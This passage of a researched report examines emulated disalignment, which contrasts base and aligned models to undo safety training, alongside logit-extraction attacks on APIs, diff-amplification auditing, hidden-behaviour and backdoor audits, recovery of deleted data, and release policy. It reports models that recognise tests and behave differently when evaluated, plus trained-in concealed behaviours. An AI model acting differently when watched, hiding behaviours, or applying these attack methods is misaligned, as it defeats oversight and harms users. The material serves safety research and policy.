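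Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and acknowledges that he didn't recover the original weights. The model also retains traces of its later training. It sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, and it can still do reasoning tasks in the original chat format, though less well. The model's Hugging Face page describes it as a research prototype with no connection to OpenAI.

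The size of the error is hard to estimate because measuring it would require the real base model, which only OpenAI has. Training on web text would also make almost any model produce something like web text, whether or not its base model wrote that way. Morris tried to limit this by making the change very small and keeping the document format close to that of pretraining, so that the model would learn as little as possible. The book passages are some evidence that the model kept material from its original pretraining, because the sample of 20,000 web documents probably didn't contain them. But they don't show that the probabilities match those of the real base model, and the original gpt-oss might also be able to reproduce the same passages.

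Neither source reports testing ED with this model. It would meet the access requirements, because anyone can run it alongside gpt-oss and this kind of fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. The contrast would isolate the effect of alignment less well than a true matched pair would, because it would include Morris's errors and miss any alignment he failed to undo. We can't judge how serious this is from the 0.3% figure, since changing a few weights can have a large effect on a model's output.

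An attacker who has to rebuild the base model also loses ED's main convenience, that it needs no training. Anyone willing to fine-tune an open-weight model could remove its refusals directly, using methods like those described earlier, and would then need to run only one model. Withholding the base model therefore does more to stop ED than to stop people from undoing an open-weight model's safety training.

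### Closed services

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned a logit for every token when they wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Some services returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step. Many also let users apply a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI allowed this for up to 300 tokens at a time.

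*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) suggests that providers withhold full probability distributions mostly to avoid sending a very long list of numbers for each token, since a vocabulary can have 100,000 entries. They may also want to prevent abuse, because full distributions reveal a lot about a model and a competitor could use them to train a copy.

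Both papers found that even the restricted interfaces revealed more than providers intended. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a logit for every token, which leaves a pattern in the output that outsiders can detect. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers.

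OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. They did this to protect their models from copying, not to stop people from reversing safety training, but the restrictions also hinder ED.

Each way of restricting access has a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but people use it to make output follow a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues cite proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, the two methods closest to ED, as examples of the second use. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve only some of its uses. It could also allow logit bias or log-probabilities but not both in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the logits would hide the pattern but might make the model less useful.

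Hiding log-probabilities doesn't fully hide a model's next-token distribution if the service still offers logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one complete distribution from a service like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800,000 requests without log-probabilities and 25,000 with them. Extensive preparatory work could reduce the 25,000 to about 800. ED needs a new distribution for every token, so even at 800 requests each, a 256-token response would take more than 200,000 requests. These estimates all assume logit bias, and no method was known to work without it when Finlayson and colleagues wrote.

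Zhou and colleagues left open whether a partial list of log-probabilities, such as the top five that GPT-4 then offered, would be enough for ED. An attacker would also need a suitable second model with the same vocabulary. Since then, many services have stopped offering even partial lists, at least for their newer models.

Within about a year, Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models and then stopped returning them for newer ones. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that developers could get log-probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each step. Later, a developer reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked with two newer models until that day and now returned an error. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or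 a decision, and was told, without a reason, that the models were working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

Other providers are similarly restrictive. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for logit bias and never returns log-probabilities. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists both features as unsupported.

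OpenAI's own service is less consistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, users report that they could still get log-probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. For some of these models, the service returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed when asked for two or more alternatives. The users couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or a bug.

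Withholding probabilities may not be enough in the long run. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can steer some commercial models during generation using only sampled text.

The restrictions also limit legitimate uses. Dong's examples include sending a classification to a human when the model's top two choices are nearly tied, and checking whether documents retrieved for a question support the answer. Finlayson and colleagues add that outsiders can use the pattern in a model's outputs to check on its provider. If the outputs change but the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model, while a new pattern suggests a more thorough update. The same test can reveal that a company is selling access to someone else's open-weight model under its own name. They concluded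 that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need for services to change their practices, but the risks they considered were leaked trade secrets and copied models, not reversed safety training.

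## What else can be learned by contrasting a model before and after training?

Auditors use the arithmetic of emulated disalignment (ED) to find out what a stage of training did to a model. Most reverse the sign, so the output exaggerates the effects of training instead of undoing them. Side effects too rare for ordinary tests to catch can then become common enough to notice. The same contrast can recover data that a developer has deleted from a model.

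### Exaggerating what training changed

In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described the auditing method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Logit diff amplification, as researchers now call the method, draws each token using the logits

after + α · (after − before)

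where "before" and "after" stand for the model before and after some stage of training. With the same labels, ED's formula is

before + α · (before − after)

In the ideal theory for whole responses, amplification weights each response y by before(y) · exp((1 + α) · r), and ED weights it by before(y) · exp(−α · r), where r is the implicit reward. So amplification boosts the responses that training made more likely, while ED boosts the ones it made less likely.

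Others had already pushed aligned models further from their base models to make them safer. The realignment method that gives the aligned model a weight above 1 uses the same formula, and Bach and colleagues' penalty on tokens the base model favours is closely related. Aranguri and McGrath push in the same direction to look for unintended changes from training.

Suppose training raises the chance of a token that begins a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A tester who draws a hundred samples will probably miss it. With α at 1, amplification multiplies that chance by about ten again, to about 1 in 100. As with ED, setting α too high ruins the text.

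### What amplification found

The first case study is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on flawed data about one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study this with data in which every example is bad. Aranguri and McGrath thought real datasets are more likely to be mostly sound, so they mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions and trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture. They then asked the models about an unhappy marriage.

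When 5% of the advice was bad, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification raised this to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. However, a language model judged which answers were harmful, and its standard was low. One printed example merely suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

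The second case study looked for a side effect early in training. OLMo 2 1B was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before this stage, it refused a particular request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 samples, and afterwards it complied in 1 of 100. When this training was 5% complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. A developer could therefore have spotted the problem at that point. But the case study tested only one request, and it didn't measure how often amplification raises a false alarm by bringing out behaviour that the finished model never develops.

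In the third, someone had trained a model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase turned up in 1 of 5,000 ordinary samples and 1 of 50 amplified ones. This could show an auditor that the model has a backdoor and what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. The model occasionally leaked the phrase even without amplification, so a more careful attacker might be harder to catch.

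The right α depends on how far apart the two models are. It ranged from 0.3 to 20 across the case studies. OLMo needed the highest value because its early checkpoints had barely changed. Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification detects behaviours but makes them look more common than they are. In the OLMo test, the amplified early checkpoint complied four times as often as the finished model.

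Anthropic has used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) compares the model with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as altering files. Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the earlier models to remark that it was in a test. Amplifying the differences made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response.

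This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic takes the result as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may register that a scenario is artificial even when it doesn't say so. But the amplified model isn't the released one, and exaggerating a general habit of mentioning tests could produce the same result. Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from a different experiment, in which researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios before the suppression, but took them in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios when some of these representations were suppressed.

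Amplification also made Sonnet 4.5 blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and suggests that more of that training might make the model rude. Amplification can therefore give a rough preview of what more training of the same kind would do.

### Working back to the true rate

Amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs, and two later methods try to recover the true frequency. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) combines a model's logits with those of a less safe version, which developers usually have. It measures how often the behaviour occurs in mixtures where it is common, then extrapolates to the safer model. This takes one-thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing.

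Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use ED's formula to find out how often a failure still happens after training has suppressed it. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model usually produces no failures in 2,000 ordinary samples. It failed in 124 of 1,024 samples when they used the formula to push it well past its base model, in the direction away from the fine-tuned one.

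To get from that figure to the ordinary rate, they need to know how fast the failure rate changes with α. Let *d* be a token's log-probability before training minus its log-probability after. As α rises, the log-probability of a given response changes at the rate

Σ (*d* of the token − average *d* at that step)

where the sum runs over the response's tokens and the average is over all the tokens the amplified model might have chosen. The mean of this quantity over the failed responses is exactly the slope, *s*, of the logarithm of the failure rate at that α. If the slope stays the same all the way back, then

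log P(base) ≈ log P(α) − α · *s*

log P(fine-tuned) ≈ log P(α) − (α + 1) · *s*

since the base model is at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = −1. The slope flattens once nearly every response is a failure, so the measurement has to come before that point. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable α from the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model, which they can estimate without checking any responses for failures.

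Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. One was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Some of the failures were as rare as a few in 100,000, and counting failures that rare can take hundreds of thousands of samples. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, which a program can check, so they provide little evidence about harmful conversation. However, Pernice and Aranguri report that extending a trend in this way can predict the rate of rare harmful behaviours.

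Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that ED exploits the same contrast, and point out that anyone who can run their method already has the less safe model. The formula can also be used for defence. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) used it to steer a protein-designing model away from a version trained on toxins.

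### Reading the difference without generating text

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues used on the cake-baking model, avoids the problem of choosing α. It runs both models over the same ordinary web text and records the tokens whose logits training raised most at each position. It typically records the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts. The tokens that appear most often on these lists are clues to what the training was about.

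Diff Mining can detect a change that amplification misses. If training raised a token's logit but left the token very improbable, the text might become incoherent before α was high enough for the token to appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't sample tokens.

The hardest test involved a model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with a model of this kind, some teams of auditors failed even after tens of hours. Kocher and colleagues tested a public replica built on Llama 3.3 70B and found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs in a single pass. The choice of text affects which tokens appear. Spanish and multilingual text also brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

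A list of tokens gives an auditor subjects to investigate. An auditor who sees "chocolate" might ask the model for recipes, but the token doesn't show what the model will do with them. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose. They link "math" to a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs might have learned little from that token.

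### Behaviours that models deny

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for comparing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from conversations demonstrating it.

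*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies two kinds of contrast to these models. One subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, keeps only the strongest component of each difference, and adds that back to the base model. The hope is that this keeps the hidden behaviour but drops the training to conceal it.

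*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about this technique, reports success rates of 85–98% for the models trained on documents and 18–38% for those trained on conversations. An AI investigator read the altered model's answers to 15 questions and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. AuditBench suits the technique because each of its models has exactly one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 false beliefs, the investigator identified none when only the strongest component was kept and three when the two or three strongest components were kept.

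The other contrast, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, and did about as well. It also works without the base model if the reference has a safety prompt. This resembles the base-only contrast in the ED experiments, which used a difference in prompts instead of a difference in training. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning pushes safety-related tokens below the level at which they would normally appear but leaves them recoverable.

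Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, likewise need no earlier checkpoint. They run a model once as normal and once with a prompt that tells it to show the behaviour they are looking for, then score each token by

log p(token) + β · log p(token, given the behaviour prompt)

where β sets the strength. Because the method adds the two scores instead of subtracting one, a token does well only if it is reasonably likely under both prompts, so the text stays natural.

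Skapars and Manino tested four models with roughly 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours. The full method, which also revises the simulated user's messages between attempts, outperformed the auditing tool it extends in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm, Qwen3.5-4B's average score rose from 51% to 100%. These scores are a judge model's ratings of how strongly the conversations showed the behaviour, so 51% doesn't mean that the model encourages self-harm half the time in ordinary use. For six of the combinations, they also counted how many ordinary replies it took to match one steered reply, and found between 11 and 898.

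The auditor has to name the behaviour in advance, which amplification doesn't require. The method also depends on the model following the behaviour prompt. Gemma-4-E4B sometimes refused to, which may explain why its score for encouraging self-harm never passed 50%.

### Recovering deleted data

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. The most thorough way to remove data from a language model is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without that data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, asked whether someone who kept the old model could use the retrained one to recover the deleted data.

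They fine-tuned one copy of a model on a whole dataset (the old model) and another on the same dataset with 10% removed (the new model). The simulated attacker had both models and the opening of each deleted passage, usually its first half, and tried to reproduce the rest. The attack exaggerates how the old model differs from the new one, using ED's formula with the old model in place of the base model and the new model in place of the aligned model. The table shows how often each approach reproduced the missing text exactly.

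| Deleted data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

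In a further test on invented patient records, the rate rose from 14% with the old model alone to 21% with both.

Retraining protected the data from anyone who had only the new model. Someone with the old model could already extract a good deal, and the new model helped them extract more. The gain was largest with Phi-1.5, where the extraction rate more than doubled on two of the three datasets. The gain was smaller when the old model had memorised the data more thoroughly, because there was less left to extract.

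Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated training data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, reduced the leak only slightly. Adding random noise during training worked better, but only at levels that badly damaged the model. A developer who has released a model's weights can't recall the old copies, so publishing a corrected version may expose the data it leaves out. The attacker must already know part of each passage, which limits the danger mostly to targeted searches, such as for the records of a named patient.

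### What outside auditors lose without the earlier model

A developer can make these comparisons privately with its own checkpoints, as Anthropic did. If it doesn't publish the checkpoints, outsiders can't use amplification in its original form, Diff Mining, the comparison of weights or the methods for estimating rare failures. If the model is closed, publishing the checkpoint alone wouldn't let outsiders use that form of amplification or Diff Mining, because both also require the finished model's logits.

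They lose least when they already know what to look for. They can then contrast a model with itself under different prompts, as Skapars and Manino do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains between 3% and 25% of a suspect model's parameters towards a particular behaviour. The behaviour emerges more readily if the model already had it, and this difference was enough to tell seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B.

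Side effects that nobody thought to ask about are harder to find this way. Outsiders can still compare one public release with another. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that using a language model to find differences in behaviour worked about as well as a method that uses the models' internals. But two releases may differ in many ways, and comparing ordinary responses will seldom reveal a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

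There is little direct evidence on how much a second model helps. According to *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, AI agents that could compare two models did better than agents that examined only one when the change in behaviour was subtle. In another test, agents with access to the base model found differences but missed the secret behaviour that developers had trained into the test model. The post attributes this failure to the test model.

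Which earlier checkpoint a developer publishes also matters, because auditors who want to check one stage of training need the checkpoint from just before it. A published base model is often several stages too early. In the medical-advice and OLMo tests, the "before" model was a chat model that had not yet gone through the stage under examination. Amplifying the difference from a purely pretrained model would also have exaggerated all the effects of chat training, which might have hidden the side effect.

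## Should developers publish base models alongside aligned ones?

Publishing a base model alongside its aligned version probably adds less risk than publishing open weights in the first place. Emulated disalignment needs both models, but anyone who downloads an aligned model can fine-tune its refusals away, and anyone who downloads a base model already has one that answers many harmful requests. Carefully selecting the pretraining data looks like better protection against the spread of dangerous technical knowledge than withholding one of the two models.

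### The case against open release

Zhou and colleagues call for reconsidering open access to language models, including those with safety training. Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, and argued in 2023 that releasing language models openly, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Zhou and colleagues dispute this because people could misuse a strong base model and its safe version together, in a way the developer never intended. They don't specify which models developers should withhold, or how capable a model must be to justify withholding it. They also leave defences to later research, suggesting only more robust alignment training for open models.

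The paper's argument combines a claim about open weights with a claim about releasing a base model alongside its aligned version. Open weights may be dangerous because nobody can monitor their use or take them back, but that also applies to a model released alone. ED's results mainly address whether the two models are more dangerous together than either is alone.

One way to judge whether to publish a base model is by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a Commerce Department agency's report to the US president, applies this test to open weights. It counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models and other technology, and goes beyond what models already in circulation make possible.

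The same test applies to a pair of models. If a developer has already published a base model, publishing the aligned model too helps an attacker fairly little, adding only three to eight percentage points on harmful queries over the base-only contrast. It also gives ordinary users a much safer model.

If a developer has published only the aligned model, publishing the base model too makes ED possible. But much of the extra risk comes from the base model itself, which accounted for more than half of the total increase with Llama-2. The developer should therefore worry first about what people can do with the base model alone.

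Marginal risk is an imperfect guide to release decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. NTIA likewise cautions that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

### Fine-tuning as an alternative

The main objection to withholding base models is that anyone with an open-weight model can already remove its safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. One team undid the safety training of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that attackers can prompt the aligned model to write the examples.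 A fine-tuned model should also keep more of the chat training that ED undoes, so it is likely to follow instructions better, and it needs only half as much memory as ED.

ED needs no training, so people can share it as a short program and download both models from the developer's official page. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes, but ED doesn't produce a modified model. Fine-tuned models are also easy to pass on, because one skilled person can do the training and everyone else can download the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models. Running one of these takes less effort than running ED.

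It is less clear whether ED produces more dangerous answers than the usual attack, which fine-tunes a model on harmful answers. On the openly published pairs, Zhou and colleagues compared ED only with other methods that need no training. Their controlled experiment included trained models, but those learned from reversed preferences instead. Zhao and colleagues' results favour the usual attack, since their small models steered large chat models far more successfully after harmful fine-tuning.

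ED would matter more if fine-tuning became harder, for example because hosting sites removed uncensored models quickly or developers found safety training that survives fine-tuning. However, the size of the newest models makes ED harder to use. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. One group can fine-tune a model for everyone else, but every user of ED has to run two models at once.

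### Who publishes base models?

Many of the best-known developers of open-weight models have published both base and aligned versions. The experiments in earlier sections used base models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma), Mistral and the research institute Ai2 (OLMo), all of which also published chat models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot published both versions of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 and Kimi K2 in 2025, respectively. OpenAI is the main exception among the large developers, since it released only the aligned versions of gpt-oss.

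A published base model may not suit researchers' needs. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested chat models from four families and wanted to compare each with its base model. They did this only for OLMo-3 because, they said, no other family had a matched pair of the same size under a comparable licence. Meta does publish a base version of one model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, so the obstacle there may have been its licence, which is more restrictive than OLMo's.

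Meta's claim about Llama 2 and the benefits that Tse and colleagues list both concern open models in general, but those benefits don't all depend on the same kind of model. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers mainly needs the aligned model. Someone building an assistant for a language with few speakers might prefer to start from the base model, because it has no chat behavior to train away. Only researchers studying the effects of alignment need both.

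### Four release choices

The table compares the options for a developer with one base model and one aligned model.

| Published | What ED could still do | Other misuse that remains | What researchers and other developers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | ED works in full | People can fine-tune the aligned model or use the base model directly | Nothing |
| Aligned model only | ED needs a substitute, such as a related base model or a rebuilt one | People can fine-tune the refusals away | A starting point without chat training, and a direct view of what alignment changed |
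| Base model only | A weaker form works with two prompts, and full ED becomes possible if someone else makes an aligned version | The base model answers many harmful requests without an attack | A ready-made assistant, and the developer's own safety training |
| Neither | Very little, if the service hides token probabilities | Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning where the service allows it, and theft of the weights | Private use on their own machines, and most independent study |

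Publishing only the base model is probably the worst of these choices. It would take the safer model away from everyone who isn't attacking it, while only slightly reducing what an attacker can do. Zhou and colleagues' argument that more safety training means more potential harm might seem to favor leaving the safe version out, but other people would probably turn the base model into an assistant anyway, perhaps with less attention to safety.

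Publishing only the aligned model makes ED less convenient but not impossible, as the rebuilt base model for gpt-oss suggests. It also hinders research, as Burnat and Davidson's study illustrates. They gave models the same 20 tasks, each presented as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a plain request. OLMo-3's chat model refused 59.3% of the time when the task was presented as an evaluation and 47.5% of the time when it was a plain request. It complied harmfully 3.6% of the time in the evaluation framing and 7.1% of the time in the live-user framing.

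This is worrying because safety tests are supposed to predict how a model will behave in real use. The base model showed the opposite pattern, refusing about 11 points less often in the evaluation than with a live user. So the chat model's extra caution during evaluations must have come from training after pretraining, which Burnat and Davidson couldn't have established without the base model. They describe the study as a pilot, and 20 tasks are too few for firm conclusions. With a second automatic judge, the effect for OLMo-3's chat model went in the same direction, but the differences between model families were much weaker.

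Keeping both models closed prevents most uses of ED, but closed services have weaknesses too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through the provider's fine-tuning service. Someone could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Withholding both models also causes much larger losses than withholding one, especially for people who can't afford to train their own.

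A developer can vary who gets access to a model and when. Tse and colleagues recommend considering staged releases, access for vetted researchers, and downloads limited to approved users. Their example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

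The same approach could apply to a base model alone. A developer could publish the aligned model first, give the base model to researchers who need it, and decide later whether to publish it more widely. Waiting keeps more options open, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

ED may also work better if the developer saves the "base" model after it has learned to follow instructions but before safety training, as the Alpaca results suggest.

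Some developers produce checkpoints during training that have instruction tuning but little safety training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose instruction tuning included only about 16,000 refusal examples out of 3.7 million, with most of the safety behaviour coming from a later stage. Publishing a checkpoint from just before such a stage would probably give ED a cleaner difference to reverse. Both auditors and attackers would want that checkpoint.

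### Can filtering the training data make a pair safer?

A developer who wants to publish both models could try to train them so that reversing the safety training achieves less. The most promising evidence is for filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the base model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filter first searched each document for listed terms. The strict version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the final part of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

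O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not especially dangerous themselves. In the harder form of the test, where a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, within several hundred steps or fewer.

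In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The questions and texts they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble.

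They didn't test contrasting two checkpoints. Their models had no instruction tuning, so there was no ordinary chat version to subtract. But the theory behind ED gives some reason for optimism. ED changes how likely a model is to give each answer it can already produce, so subtracting one model from the other can't supply a fact that neither has learned. ED might still remove a refusal, but the answer would probably be confident and wrong. A classifier might well flag that answer as harmful, so filtering could make a pair much less dangerous without lowering its harmful rate under ED.

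Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

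Filtering also seems to be much less effective against hateful language. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered out harmful text more generally. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts with examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave.

They hypothesise that knowledge and behaviour come from training data in different ways. Technical knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge, so a model can put an insult together from ordinary words and what it has learned about people from harmless text. Other researchers have suggested that a model may need to see harmful text to recognise it and avoid producing it.

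Filtering would therefore probably do little about the insults and prejudice that ED often produced. It would help most with requests for dangerous technical instructions, which the paper's experiments tested far less.

### Can safety training resist reversal?

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive further fine-tuning, but results so far are discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods in minutes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge after pretraining. Even harmless training can remove safeguards. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models were unaffected.

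Tamper resistance also addresses a different problem from the one ED poses, since ED doesn't change any weights. If the developer adds safeguards only after pretraining, the published base model doesn't have them, and an attacker can use it directly. A developer who relies on such safeguards would therefore have more reason to withhold the base model. Tse and colleagues list the attacks that a worst-case test of safeguards should cover, including fine-tuning, steering, pruning and merging models, but they don't specifically include contrasting two published checkpoints.

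The training method closest to ED is targeted completion, which Bach and colleagues developed from their work on base-favoured tokens. For each point in a harmful response, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits are highest under the base model relative to the aligned model. Training then penalises the aligned model for giving these tokens logits far from zero. To preserve general abilities, the model also practises on mathematics problems by imitating a "teacher" with the logits

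1.2 · aligned − 0.2 · base

This is ED's formula with α = −1.2, so the teacher is slightly further from the base model than the aligned model is.

The method worked well against several attacks. The success rate of prefill attacks fell as follows:

| Model | Before | After targeted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
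| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, it also cut the success rate of an attack, which adds automatically optimised text to the prompt, from 51.0% to 0.4%. In all four models, ordinary fine-tuning still weakened the safety training, but less than before.

Bach and colleagues didn't test their method against ED, and it might make ED stronger, because it suppresses the same tokens that ED promotes. If training makes these tokens less likely under the aligned model while the base model stays the same, their log-ratios become more negative, so ED promotes them more. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' claim that safer models become more harmful when reversed. But many of these tokens are punctuation and common words, so ED's output might become incoherent at a lower α. Running ED on the base model and the retrained model would show which effect is larger.

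Any defence that changes only the aligned model faces a similar difficulty. If the base model complies with harmful requests and the aligned model refuses them, their predictions must differ, and ED exploits that difference. To publish both models more safely, a developer would have to make the base model safer too. Filtering the pretraining data does this by limiting the model's harmful knowledge. Pretraining on examples of refusal may also help, since ED would then start from a model that complies less often. Neither approach guarantees that contrasting the two models will be harmless, but both make the base model safer if an attacker uses it directly, without ED.

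### What official guidance covers

In its glossary, NTIA distinguishes between the weights of pretrained models, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models, and it notes that a company can publish a base model while keeping the product it builds from that model closed. But its definition of potentially dangerous models doesn't depend on this distinction. The definition covers models that could easily be modified to pose a serious risk, even if they come with safeguards, so a base model and its aligned version would usually both qualify.

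The definition also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes the 7-billion-parameter models in the main ED experiment. NTIA acknowledges that size is an imperfect guide, because newer small models can match older large ones. In 2024 it concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks.

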